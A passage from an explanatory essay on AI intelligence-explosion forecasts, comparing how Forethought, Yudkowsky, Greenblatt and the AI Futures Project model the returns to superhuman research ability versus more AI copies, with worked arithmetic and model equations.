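k SDs are worth g^(k/p) copies

the pace with that many copies is (g^(k/p))^p = g^k

The exponent p cancels out because the forecast converts ability into copies and then back into ability. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on whether p correctly describes what hundreds of real copies would do.

The remaining assumption is that g stays constant. Going from the best human researcher to something 1 SD better must speed up research by the same factor as going from an average researcher to one 1 SD better, and so must every later step. The model forecasts too much progress if later steps help less, and too little if they help more. Data from human researchers can show how much the first steps help, but can't show that the superhuman steps help equally.

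The cancellation also fails for any parallel equivalents that really are copies, because copies run into limits. But copies are a small part of the total in Forethought's model. Each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, so a millionfold gain in efficiency counts as a trillion parallel equivalents. Drawing on Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Forethought suggests that a gain of that size might in practice mean a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. Most of the trillion would then have to come from greater ability.

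Finally, the parallel penalty p drops out only if the same value applies in both directions. Forethought sets its multiplier of 2 without reference to p, then varies p between 0.15 and 0.6 in the simulations. The forecast therefore depends on p, and Forethought knows of no good evidence that helps determine p's value.

### How much does ability speed up research?

Davidson later worked out what his median assumptions imply about the value of ability. A tenfold increase in effective compute is 3.32 doublings. Each counts as two doublings of software, for a total of 6.64, and with p at 0.3 the pace of progress doubles 6.64 × 0.3 ≈ 2 times. His assumptions therefore imply that a model trained with ten times the effective compute makes research about four times as fast. The speedup would be about 2 times at the low end of Forethought's range for p and 16 times at the high end.

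Davidson then checked the figure of 4 against separate evidence. A survey asked researchers at AI companies how much faster progress would be if top experts replaced other staff. He combined their answers with Redwood Research's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker expert from a stronger one.

Davidson's first attempt gave only about 1.5. A reader noticed that he had used the wrong survey figure, 2.5, which was the speedup from replacing a company's actual staff with top researchers. An actual staff already includes some top researchers. When a company improves its AI model, every copy improves, so the right comparison is between a company staffed entirely by median researchers and one staffed entirely by top ones. The survey figure for that speedup was 6.25, which raised Davidson's result to 2.2.

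Forethought's other numbers allow a rough reconstruction. It assumes the median researcher at a leading AI company is about the thousandth best in the world. Moving from thousandth to first takes about 2.25 orders of magnitude of effective compute on Redwood Research's conversion. If that multiplies the pace by 6.25, each order of magnitude multiplies it by 6.25^(1/2.25), or roughly 2.2. The same calculation with the original 2.5 gives 1.5.

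The gap between 2.2 and 4 is large enough to change the forecast. At 2.2, doubling training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.1 doublings of copies instead of 2. After the other adjustments, this lowers r from 1.2 to about 0.7. With r at 0.7 and the other parameters unchanged, the first year after full automation would produce about 1.7 years' worth of AI progress instead of a little over three. AI would still improve faster than it does today, but the pace would fall from the start. For r to reach 1, a tenfold increase in effective compute would have to make research about 3.2 times as fast.

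Davidson called the discrepancy fairly big and said he might have given too much weight to ability. He also had a reason to distrust a figure as low as 1.5, which seemed to make doubling effective compute less useful than doubling the number of copies. That objection doesn't apply to the corrected figure of 2.2. With p at 0.3, doubling the copies speeds up research by 23%, while doubling effective compute speeds it up by 13% if the figure is 1.5 and by 27% if it is 2.2.

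The true value could still be well above 2.2. Redwood Research assumes that a company would use part of any gain to run more copies or make them faster, so putting the whole gain into ability should achieve more. The survey answers are guesses too, and the reader who corrected Davidson thought a reasonable margin of error would include 4.

Even if 2.2 is right, whether r is below 1 also depends on p. If p were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the same evidence would put r just above 1. The historical data show how fast software improved as the number of researchers grew. If those extra researchers did little to speed up progress, ideas must have been running out slowly for software to improve as fast as it did. A given boost from smarter researchers would then improve software more.

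Davidson thinks returns to ability might also increase near the top of the human range. The first researcher able to see a certain kind of idea can choose from all the easy examples, while a median researcher competes with many equals. He suggests comparing the best researcher with the tenth best instead of the median. By Redwood Research's conversion, only about 0.75 orders of magnitude of effective compute separate those two. If replacing the tenth best with the best also made progress 6.25 times as fast, a tenfold increase in effective compute would speed up research more than elevenfold.

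## The case that no number of human researchers equals a superhuman one

Davidson had checked his figures in response to a reader on the forum LessWrong, where he had posted Forethought's August 2025 paper. The reader asked why it was reasonable to model a gain in ability as an increase in the number of copies, since the paper's data come from human-level researchers and almost no data exist on researchers with a very different, superhuman range of abilities.

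The reader thought that a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might make advances in a month that almost no number of humans working in parallel could make in the same time. The one exception, given in a footnote, was that an enormous number of people might get there by something closer to brute-force search than to thinking. The reader accepted that such advances are probably impossible to model, but that is a problem for the forecast if greater intelligence turns out to be the main cause of the explosion.

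### Why numbers might not make up for ability

The reader offered three reasons to take the possibility seriously, and called them intuition pumps rather than evidence. One comes from the history of science, where historians disagree about whether a few geniuses drive most progress. The answer probably differs between fields. Where progress depends on understanding something deep, the ability of the best researcher should matter more than the number of researchers.

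The reader thinks that machine learning currently depends less on deep understanding than other hard sciences do, but that this could change once the researchers are superhuman. The reader mentioned interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained network; agent foundations, a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems; and old-fashioned symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules of reasoning by hand. People have made some progress on all three, and none looks fundamentally impossible. If improving AI came to depend on understanding very complicated things, the pace of progress would depend on how capable the best researchers were.

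The last reason comes from a thought experiment. Imagine a smart person who could memorise and understand the entire internet. This person would be unlike any group of humans, because no group holds all that knowledge in one head. They might easily find many ideas that are nearly impossible for everyone else to discover. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has similarly argued that a language model with human-level ability should be able to connect facts that no person has ever read together. The reader added that each time a company builds an AI more intelligent than anything before it, that AI might find another set of ideas that are easy only for it.

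These reasons aren't equally strong. The first matters for AI only if machine learning is, or becomes, a field where progress depends on a few exceptional minds, so it relies on the second, which is a guess about the future. The third could hold even if machine learning stays as it is, and it conflicts most directly with how forecasters use the historical data.

### Chimpanzees, Kasparov and Moore's law

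Yudkowsky had made the same objection to different forecasters in 2013. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart on which Moore's law ran smoothly past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend set by human engineers after minds that powerful took over the engineering. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect backwards. He argued that the pace of chip improvement depends on how able the engineers are and how difficult the problem is, so better engineers should break the trend.

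He compared the mistake to one the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed stopped trying, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the trade-off shifted. It had depended on the policy in force when economists measured it. Similarly, estimates of r come from a period when humans did the research, and full automation would end that period.

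This criticism only partly applies to Forethought's growth law, which separates research effort from the difficulty of finding ideas rather than extending a trend over time. That is the kind of causal model Yudkowsky asked for. But the assumption that greater ability can be modeled as more of the same effort is still open to his criticism.

Yudkowsky argued that adding more minds to a workforce helps least, making them larger or faster helps more, and designing them better helps most. He reasoned that a fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but several slow processors can't always do the work of a fast one, because some steps must wait for others. He also argued that no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output, though a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concluded that a model in which ten chimpanzees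 can replace a person must be wrong, and that forecasts based only on the number of workers would be too low.

Yudkowsky was arguing with the economist Robin Hanson, who had forecast the effects of copying human minds into software. Hanson distrusted new abstractions about unfamiliar things and preferred those that had already proved useful where data were plentiful. He also pointed out that every model leaves out something important, and that leaving a factor out doesn't mean believing it is small. Yudkowsky agreed in general, but thought that leaving out ability in this case pushed the answer in a predictable direction. Forethought takes a position between theirs, including ability in its model and measuring its value from small differences between people.

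The chimpanzee comparison shows that a gap can be too wide for numbers to bridge, but the cause of the gap is less clear. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees, and they can talk and write, so knowledge builds up across people and centuries. A moon landing reflects all of this as well as the power of individual brains. If the gap came mainly from crossing a threshold, such as gaining the ability to pass on knowledge, there may be no similar jump above us, because a species crosses that threshold only once.

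Yudkowsky made this counterargument at length. He accepted that our ancestors had crossed such thresholds but doubted that a species as young as ours had already crossed all the important ones. Humans can't rewrite their own brains, expand onto new hardware or run long chains of reasoning without error, and an AI might do all three. It is therefore reasonable to expect further jumps, but we can't infer how large they would be or how soon an AI would reach them. The gap between the best human researcher and a slightly better system might resemble the gap between a good mathematician and a great one rather than the gap between a chimpanzee and a human.

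Yudkowsky's example of one person against a crowd is weaker. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. But Yudkowsky notes that the team played far better than its best individual members, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Yudkowsky added in a later footnote that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, while the team couldn't see his thoughts. The crowd therefore gained a good deal from its numbers and narrowly lost to an opponent who knew its plans.

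Yudkowsky also believed that science speeds up remarkably little when more scientists join it. He was not sure whether this is because discoveries have to come one after another, because problems are getting harder, or for some other reason, but he leaned towards blaming human institutions for discarding good contributions and directing able people to unimportant problems. If that explanation is right, copies of an AI could do much better than an equal number of people, since they could share skills and partial results directly. A large number of human-level AI copies might therefore solve a problem that no number of humans could.

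### What evolution suggests about building smarter minds

A superhuman researcher speeds up the loop only if it can build a successor, and Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence of how hard that is. By his dates, *Homo erectus* evolved from *Australopithecus* in about 3.2 million years, and *Homo sapiens* followed about 1.8 million years later. If every step up in intelligence were ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first.

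Brain size supports the same conclusion. As evolution improved the brain's algorithms, our ancestors could have done the same amount of thinking with a smaller brain and saved energy. Their brains grew instead, and the human brain now uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used as the algorithms improved.

Yudkowsky thinks selection for intelligence probably became much stronger in the later period, as competition between early humans came to depend more on brains. But he argues that steeply diminishing returns are still unlikely. A mutation that raises reproductive success by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population. With an advantage of 3%, the chance is 6%, and the mutation needs about 770 generations to spread through 100,000 individuals. If the benefit of each new mutation had become tiny, most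 would have died out and intelligence would have stopped improving.

In terms of the growth law, this is evidence that β, the depletion of ideas, stayed moderate up to human intelligence. But natural selection favored survival and reproduction, and a small mental advantage could have brought a large reproductive advantage, for example if people competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest. The evidence also comes from a single lineage and ends at the human level, where Davidson's forecast starts.

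### What "no number" can mean

The claim that no number of humans could do what a superhuman researcher does is false if taken literally. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who could never understand linear algebra but who, if immortal and never bored, could simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. The tape would then contain von Neumann's results, although the person writing on it wouldn't understand them. The claim becomes interesting when it is limited to numbers of people that could exist and a period as short as a month.

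Suppose one researcher working for one month has a probability p of solving a problem. If N researchers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

N has to be about 0.69/p for even odds. If one superhuman researcher has even odds of solving each of the problems below in a month, the second column shows how many ordinary researchers it would take to match it.

| One researcher's chance of success in a month | Researchers needed for even odds in a month | Time ten million researchers need for even odds |
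|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 693 | Less than a month |
| 10^-6 | 693,000 | Less than a month |
| 10^-9 | 693 million | About 6 years |
| 10^-12 | 693 billion | About 5,800 years |

A large company could hire enough people to match the superhuman researcher on the easiest problem, but on the hardest, everyone alive working for a month would have less than a 1% chance of success. Some number of people would be enough in every row, but the number needed to match one superhuman researcher grows a billionfold from top to bottom. Even these figures overstate what a crowd could do, because people with similar training tend to try the same things and fail together.

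The number of human researchers needed to match a superhuman one could grow quickly with a problem's difficulty if hard problems require several insights at once. Suppose an ordinary researcher has a 10% chance of each insight and a superhuman one has a 90% chance. This ninefold advantage multiplies with each insight required. On a problem that needs three insights, their chances of success are 0.1% and 73%, a ratio of 9^3, or 729. On a problem that needs twelve, the ratio is 9^12, or about 280 billion.

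This example depends on one person having all the insights within the same month. A large group does far better if its members can recognise each insight as progress and pass it on. Fifty ordinary researchers have a 99.5% chance of finding any given insight in a month, so they would probably finish the twelve-insight problem within a year. Adding researchers doesn't make up for lower ability when a problem can't be divided this way, or when nobody can tell a promising first step from a dead end until the last step is in place.

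Davidson's forecast could still hold even if it took an enormous number of human-level researchers to match a superhuman one, because the number of copies cancels out of it. The forecast depends on whether each further gain in ability speeds up research by the same factor, which we can test with the insights example. Doubling a researcher's chance of each insight from 10% to 20% multiplies the success rate by 8 on three-insight problems and by 4,096 on twelve-insight problems. But once the chance reaches 90%, raising it to 100% multiplies the success rate on three-insight problems by only 1.4.

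On problems of a fixed difficulty, the returns to ability start high and then fall to almost nothing. They stay high only if there are harder problems whose solutions would also make AI much better. If most progress in AI comes from solving a long series of problems that each need three insights, a superhuman researcher would soon be about as good at them as possible. But if there are problems worth solving that need twelve insights, and that nobody has been able to solve, Davidson may greatly underestimate the returns by assuming they are constant. The reader's suggestion that machine learning could come to depend on deep understanding is in effect a guess that such problems exist.

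### How a new point of view could restore easy ideas

The thought experiment about memorising the internet concerns another part of the growth law, the depletion of ideas (β). If a new kind of mind finds different improvements easy, the depletion that human researchers experienced doesn't fully apply to it.

With β at Forethought's central value of 0.25, ten doublings of software reduce the percentage improvement from a given research effort to 18% of what it was. An AI that found improvements as easily as researchers could ten doublings earlier would get 5.7 times as much from the same effort. This would multiply the pace of progress only once, and further improvements would then resume getting harder to find.

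If each new system undid part of the depletion, the effect would last. Suppose that smarter systems regularly restore a fraction f of the easy ideas that research has used up, so that β is effectively β(1 − f). Then:

r = λα / (β(1 − f)) = 1.2 / (1 − f)

If f is one fifth, r rises from 1.2 to 1.5. If f is one half, r rises to 2.4, and each doubling of software takes about 11% less time than the one before, instead of 3% less. A fairly modest version of the reader's idea would therefore make the acceleration much stronger.

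There are two reasons to expect f to be small. First, new points of view have arrived throughout the history of AI, as physicists and neuroscientists joined the field and larger computers made new experiments possible. The measured β already includes their contribution, so only an unusually large change of viewpoint would lower it further. Second, some of the benefit may arrive too early, before research is fully automated. Language models have already read much of the internet, and AI systems will start using up any ideas this makes easy to find before then.

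A human genius who alone can see a certain kind of idea can spend years working through the best ones. If an AI system could see such ideas, its company could set a million copies to look for them at once. The copies would find the easy ones quickly and then run short of new ones, unless the next system made more ideas reachable.

Lowering β can also count the same advantage twice. Outstanding human researchers presumably owe part of their success to seeing ideas that others miss. If a forecaster uses their output to estimate the value of ability, as Davidson does, the estimate already includes some of the benefit of seeing those ideas.

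### Less certain, or too low?

The reader's objection shows that the data don't cover superhuman researchers, who matter most to the forecast. That alone is no reason to expect a faster explosion, because the returns to adding them could as easily be lower than the returns measured for human researchers as higher.

Suppose the objection persuades someone to widen Forethought's range for r from a factor of three either side of 1.2 to a factor of ten, keeping the log-uniform shape. The chance that r is above 1 falls only slightly, from 58% to 54%. But values above 3.6 and values below 0.4, both excluded by the original range, now have a 26% chance each. The wider range therefore makes both an extreme explosion and a rapid fizzle more likely.

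The objection shows that the forecast is too low only if the returns to ability stay as high beyond the human range as within it, or rise. Davidson accepted that they might rise. If replacing the tenth-best researcher with the best helped as much as he guessed, r would be about 2.1 after Forethought's other adjustments, compared with 0.7 from the survey answers he had. These values are on opposite sides of the threshold, and no survey has asked researchers the question that would test his guess.

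It is also unclear what "the same returns" would mean beyond the human range. Davidson's example used steps of one standard deviation, a unit that describes how human ability varies, and there are no people ten steps above the average researcher to calibrate the scale. AI benchmarks don't solve this problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that a higher score may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, so a small increase in score could reflect a large or trivial gain in capability. Effective compute does have definite units that continue past the human level. Measured that way, Davidson's assumption becomes a testable claim that each further tenfold increase in effective compute speeds up research by the same factor as the last.

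Forethought concedes much of this in its paper. Among the limitations, it says that superhuman AI might make possible new kinds of progress that amount to a radical change of approach, or that the current approach might stop producing gains soon after full automation. The model includes neither possibility, so Forethought expects the model to underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

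### Four lines of code and forty pages

Another reader thought the paper looked far more rigorous than its evidence allowed. To estimate how much better AI software can get, Forethought guessed at the gains from several sources, including a factor of 3 to 30 from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm and a factor of 3 to 300 from better training data. The reader asked why these couldn't be 3,000 or 3 million, since the known limits of physics barely constrain them. Other inputs seemed just as weak. Several estimates of the initial speedup came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and the paper gave no real justification for its parallel penalty. The reader worried that people making real decisions would see 40 pages of growth equations and repeated "Monte Carlo" simulations and assume the forecast had strong evidence behind it.

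Davidson replied that the model is four lines of code. The paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways, and he thought that using fewer would have made the estimates worse. He said the simulation works out what a set of uncertain guesses implies and lets anyone who disagrees with them enter their own, without claiming to add precision. A third participant compared the exercise to calculating the area of a square to ten digits when its side is known only to within 10%. Davidson answered that he reports results to one significant figure, and that the model is too simple for small errors to combine in surprising ways.

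He conceded more about the limits of software. He had based those ranges on interviews about how far AI might surpass the brain, and had asked others to review the results. He agreed that the ranges should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. The paper had aimed to estimate exactly how big the explosion would be; he removed the word "exactly" and added a warning that guesswork significantly influences the results. But he maintained that the paper does contain some evidence about size. He argued that the loop may already be too weak to accelerate, and that ten years of progress would require efficiency gains of about ten orders of magnitude, more than many technologies have achieved in their entire history. He also considered his evidence at least as good as that in Yudkowsky's paper or Bostrom's book, though he admitted he was biased.

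Davidson has the stronger argument about method. A vague forecast would rest on the same guesses but make them harder to find, and critics could challenge the factor of 3 to 30 because he had written it down. The worry about how people read the results is also fair, and applies most to the probabilities. In every run of the simulation, r declines as software improves. None of the runs includes the possibility that returns to ability rise as AI systems pass the best humans, or that a new system replenishes the ideas earlier researchers had used up. The 20% chance of ten years' progress in one year therefore assumes that the first reader's objection is wrong.

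## The case for modelling research ability separately from the number of researchers

Forecasters who doubt that adding more researchers is equivalent to making researchers more able can model ability as a separate variable. This requires a scale that extends past the best human and a rule for how much faster research goes at each point on it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed a scale in June 2025, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project have built a model of AI progress around such a rule. Both approaches still extrapolate from the differences between ordinary researchers and the best ones.

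### What a tenfold gain buys

Greenblatt guessed that, once AI research is fully automated, a tenfold increase in effective compute from better algorithms would give a company three times as many copies of its AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 SD more able within its profession. He expects all three gains together because some improvements make a model cheaper to run or faster without making it smarter. A company that focused only on ability would gain perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 SD instead of 1.2.

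His median forecast is six such tenfold gains in the first year after full automation.

| | At full automation | Effect of six tenfold gains | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 3^6, or roughly 1,000 times | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a human | 50 times | 1.25^6, or roughly 4 times | 200 times |
| Ability compared with the best human AI researcher | 0.5 SD below | 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 SD | 6 to 7 SD above |

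Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the equivalent of a million workers at the start of the year and four billion at the end. Greenblatt keeps the 7.2 SD separate from this count and explains it with an imaginary profession of two million people. Someone 3 SD above the median would rank about 2,700th in the profession, someone at 4 SD would rank 63rd, and someone at 5 SD would be slightly better than anyone in it. Finding someone at 6 SD would require searching 500 Earths, and finding someone at 7 SD would require searching 400,000. The AI ends the year about 11 SD above the median, while Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends somewhere between 7 and 9 SD.

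### Where the figure of 1.2 comes from

Exams give the most direct comparison. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations (SD) on the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and by 0.5 SD on the SAT. It gained 1.0 SD on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate-school admission test, 1.4 SD on the verbal part, and 1.9 SD on an advanced calculus exam. The average gain was 1.2 SD. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which implies a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SD per tenfold increase.

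OpenAI's early reasoning models fit the same pattern. On both Codeforces (programming contests) and the AIME (a mathematics competition), o1 scored about 1 SD above o1-preview, and o3 scored about 1 SD above o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt finds a similar ratio plausible for o1 over o1-preview.

Evidence from human brains suggests a much larger effect. A person whose brain is 1 SD larger than average, or about 12% by volume, scores about 0.3 SD higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 20 successive increases of 12%, which at 0.3 SD each gives 6 SD. But developers who make a model ten times as large also train it on about ten times as much data, so the 6 SD corresponds to a hundredfold increase in training compute, or 3 SD per tenfold increase. The correlation may also overstate the effect of brain size, because ageing both shrinks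 brains and lowers scores.

The remaining evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat better than the best. It gained perhaps 1.9 SD from slightly less than three times the compute, or about 4 SD per tenfold increase. Greenblatt settles on a range of 2 to 4 SD per tenfold increase, partly because a larger version of the program needed more compute to make the same improvement. He thinks the figure might be close to 1 if the program couldn't search ahead while playing.

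He trusts the evidence from language models most and raises his estimate slightly because of the brain data, though he calls the error bars huge. None of this evidence measures research ability. A model can gain a standard deviation on the SAT without getting better at choosing experiments, and SAT takers are a much broader group than the members of one profession.

As a check, Greenblatt supposes that AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few, a gain of about 3 SD. He forecasts that the first year after automation will bring about five years of progress at the earlier rate, which would be a gain of about 7.5 SD. This is close to 7.2, but the two years are only an illustration, so the agreement adds little support.

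### Why rank gives a weaker result

Greenblatt also tried measuring ability by rank. On this scale, each tenfold gain improves an AI's rank 20-fold, for example from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th. An AI that already ranks first would become as good as the best engineer on 20 Earths. With x for the number of tenfold gains and a for a constant that differs between the scales, the share of people who are still better than the AI falls roughly as follows:

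rank scale: 10^(−a·x)

SD scale: 10^(−(a·x)²)

Each equal step up the rank scale divides the share of the profession at or above a person's level by the same number, whereas each additional SD divides it by a larger number than the last, because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its end. The two scales therefore agree fairly well among ordinary professionals but diverge at the top. In a profession of two million, a 20-fold better rank is a gain of about 1.6 SD for someone at the edge of the top quarter, but less than 0.6 SD for the best person.

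Suppose an AI starts as the tenth-best researcher and makes six tenfold gains. On the rank scale, it would then be as good as the best researcher across about six million Earths, or 7.4 standard deviations (SD) above the median. An AI at 11 SD would match the best researcher across more than 10^21 Earths.

Greenblatt prefers the SD scale beyond the human range because of Go. He estimates that the best Go program we could now train is three to eight tenfold gains past the point where programs first beat the human champion. He is confident that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and suspects it might beat the best from any number of Earths. On the SD scale, three gains add 3.6 SD, which is enough to pass the best player from a billion Earths, who is only about 3 SD above the best from one. On the rank scale, three gains would match the best player from only 8,000 Earths.

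The example is less decisive if the program is eight gains ahead, because the rank scale then reaches 26 billion Earths. Greenblatt thinks the rank scale may be more accurate near the top of the human range, where AI has historically advanced more slowly than the SD scale predicts.

Go also provides no evidence of how much a given advantage is worth in research. A slightly stronger Go player wins more games, but on some problems, ability beyond a certain point may add little. Greenblatt notes that the best researchers at AI companies achieve much more than the median ones, so he doesn't expect returns to ability to drop immediately. He still finds it plausible that they fall steeply just past the level of the best human.

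### The AI 2027 forecast

Greenblatt's numbers describe a workforce but not how fast it would do research. Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland (2025) had estimated that speed in *Takeoff Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. They divided the path to superintelligence into stages by ability and guessed how much faster AI software would improve at each stage than with human researchers alone.

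| Stage | Ability | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best programmer at coding for AI research | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human at all AI research | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the company's median and best | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best human by a similarly doubled gap at every cognitive task | 2,000 times |

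The coder and both kinds of researcher must also work 30 times as fast as the best human, and the company must be able to run 30 times as many of them as it has human researchers.

A superhuman coder speeds up programming about a hundredfold, but experiments still take time to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how a company could use this faster programming to get more from its experiments. It could concentrate its computing power on the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times), shrink experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). After a small reduction because identical copies share blind spots, the product of these factors is 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

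The 417-fold speedup mentioned earlier for an AI that matches the best human researchers came from extending this list. The additions were further savings on experiments, a factor of 2 to 8 for better research taste from having so many researchers, and a factor of 1.5 to 5 for better taste from having more capable ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the result was too high and didn't use it.

Their forecast of 25 relies on two other methods. In the first, they imagined the existing staff working 30 times as fast. They expected this to speed up progress only 7 times, because each hour of work would have a thirtieth of the computing power. Having 30 times as many researchers would multiply that by 3, and making everyone as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5. They then roughly halved the result for lack of diversity, which left 26. The second method adjusted researchers' own guesses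 about a similar scenario and gave 24.

They had only the range of human ability from which to extrapolate to researchers better than the best human. A small survey of staff at AI companies suggested that a company of top researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as one of median researchers through better taste alone. A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between top and median researchers, so they squared 3.25 to get about 10, then multiplied 25 by 10 to get 250. They got 2,000 by adding a further jump and reducing it somewhat for diminishing returns.

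They estimated the time between stages in the same way. They assumed that human researchers would need ten years to build an AI as good as the median researcher and another five to build one as good as the best, so crossing that gap multiplies cumulative effort by 1.5. Going beyond the best researcher by twice that gap multiplies it by 1.5², or 2.25, which raises the total from 15 years to about 34. AI would do those 19 additional years of human work in about 0.3 years, as the speedup grew from 25-fold to 250-fold.

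Kokotajlo and Lifland expected room for this much improvement because the best researchers are far ahead of the rest and human ability shows no sign of approaching a ceiling. They guessed that a thousand or a million more Earths would produce someone with ten times the taste of today's best. Like Davidson's reader, they saw that if AI eventually makes discoveries that humans never would, the speedup over humans is infinite, and they weren't sure how to handle that.

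Kokotajlo and Lifland thought Davidson's doubling of r for smarter models was too small. Forethought's data measure how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an older model. Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted to know how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a newer model, and thought this factor could be far larger, or infinite. They argued that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without ever playing as well as the top programs.

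### The equations of the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the project replaced these stage-by-stage guesses with a system of equations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls parallel workers a much less natural unit than research taste, and expects better taste to drive most of any software intelligence explosion. In the model, all AI capabilities depend on effective compute E, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency S.

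Coding comes first. For each coding task i, the labour G_i is the sum of human labour H_i and the computing power A_i that the company gives to AI programmers, multiplied by their efficiency η_i:

G_i = H_i + η_i · A_i

L = (average of G_i^(−2) over all tasks)^(−1/2)

An AI's efficiency at a task is zero until effective compute reaches that task's threshold, then grows as a power of effective compute. Labour on different tasks is combined with an exponent of −2, so fast work on some tasks barely makes up for slow work on others. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks and applies 100 times as much labour to each as people did, while all the programmers move to the other half. Total coding labour L then rises only about 2.8-fold.

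The model next combines coding labour with the computing power for experiments, C, to get experiment throughput X:

X = (w · (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) · (L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

The exponent of 0.5 is a parallel penalty, which reduces the 2.8-fold gain in the example to 1.7-fold. The weight w sets the relative importance of compute. Because ρ is negative, the available compute limits throughput no matter how much coding labour is added.

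Research taste, T, measures how much a company learns from each experiment:

T = 3.7^(k / 3.1)

k = s · log E + constant

Here k is the number of standard deviations (SDs) by which a researcher exceeds the human median. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the best of a thousand researchers, at 3.1 SDs, has a taste of 3.7. An AI gains SDs in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, at a rate s that the forecasters estimated from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various tests. AIs replace the researchers they surpass, and the company's taste is the average over all who remain.

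Finally, taste multiplies throughput, and the growth law turns the product into better software:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · T · X, leaving out a constant

Neither the parallel penalty nor the ceiling on throughput applies to taste, so doubling taste always doubles the pace of research. Adding copies doesn't improve taste at all, whereas in the 417-fold estimate, large numbers of researchers improved it more than ability did.

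Better taste alone, without extra coding or compute, could keep progress accelerating if taste improves fast enough as software improves. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, T is proportional to S^m when hardware is fixed. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(m − β), so progress accelerates if m is above β. Lifland's median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so growth would slow. Each doubling of the pace of research would take 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before.

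At these values, a tenfold gain in effective compute would improve taste 1.8-fold, short of the 2.1-fold needed to keep progress accelerating. In 38% of Lifland's simulations, taste does improve fast enough (m exceeds β). Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 60%, but that estimate also includes gains from extra copies. The AI 2027 forecast was more aggressive than either, with each doubling taking about 0.7 times as long as the last. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, most of the change since that forecast came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI acquires taste.

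The AI Futures Project revised the model in 2026 without changing how it treats taste. In April, it updated data and parameter values. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The update also introduced ways to predict full automation of coding from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers.

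After new tests of AI's research taste, Lifland raised the value of the top researcher from 3.7 to 4 and the rate at which AI gains SDs by about 10%. If everything else stayed as it was in December, m would rise to about 0.29, and each doubling would take 7% longer than the last, rather than 20% longer. Kokotajlo already used a rate about 40% higher than Lifland's original one. By the same arithmetic, his rate gives an m of about 0.38, at which progress would accelerate.

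Events have since moved faster than the model predicted. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to the AI speedup they infer for November 2026.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, simplifies the AI Futures Model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The simplified model doesn't rely on superhuman research taste, yet in most of its simulations AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035. The model also has a growing supply of chips, though, so it doesn't show that better software alone could achieve this.

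### Fifty times better ideas

The formula for taste assumes that research value grows exponentially in SDs. Each SD multiplies it by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53, whether the researcher is ordinary or far beyond any human. A reader who had discussed the model with its developers questioned this. Someone 9 SD above the median would find research ideas 3.7^(9/3), or about 50 times, better than the median researcher's, and the reader had no idea whether that was true. (The reader rounded 3.1 to 3; the exact formula gives 45.)

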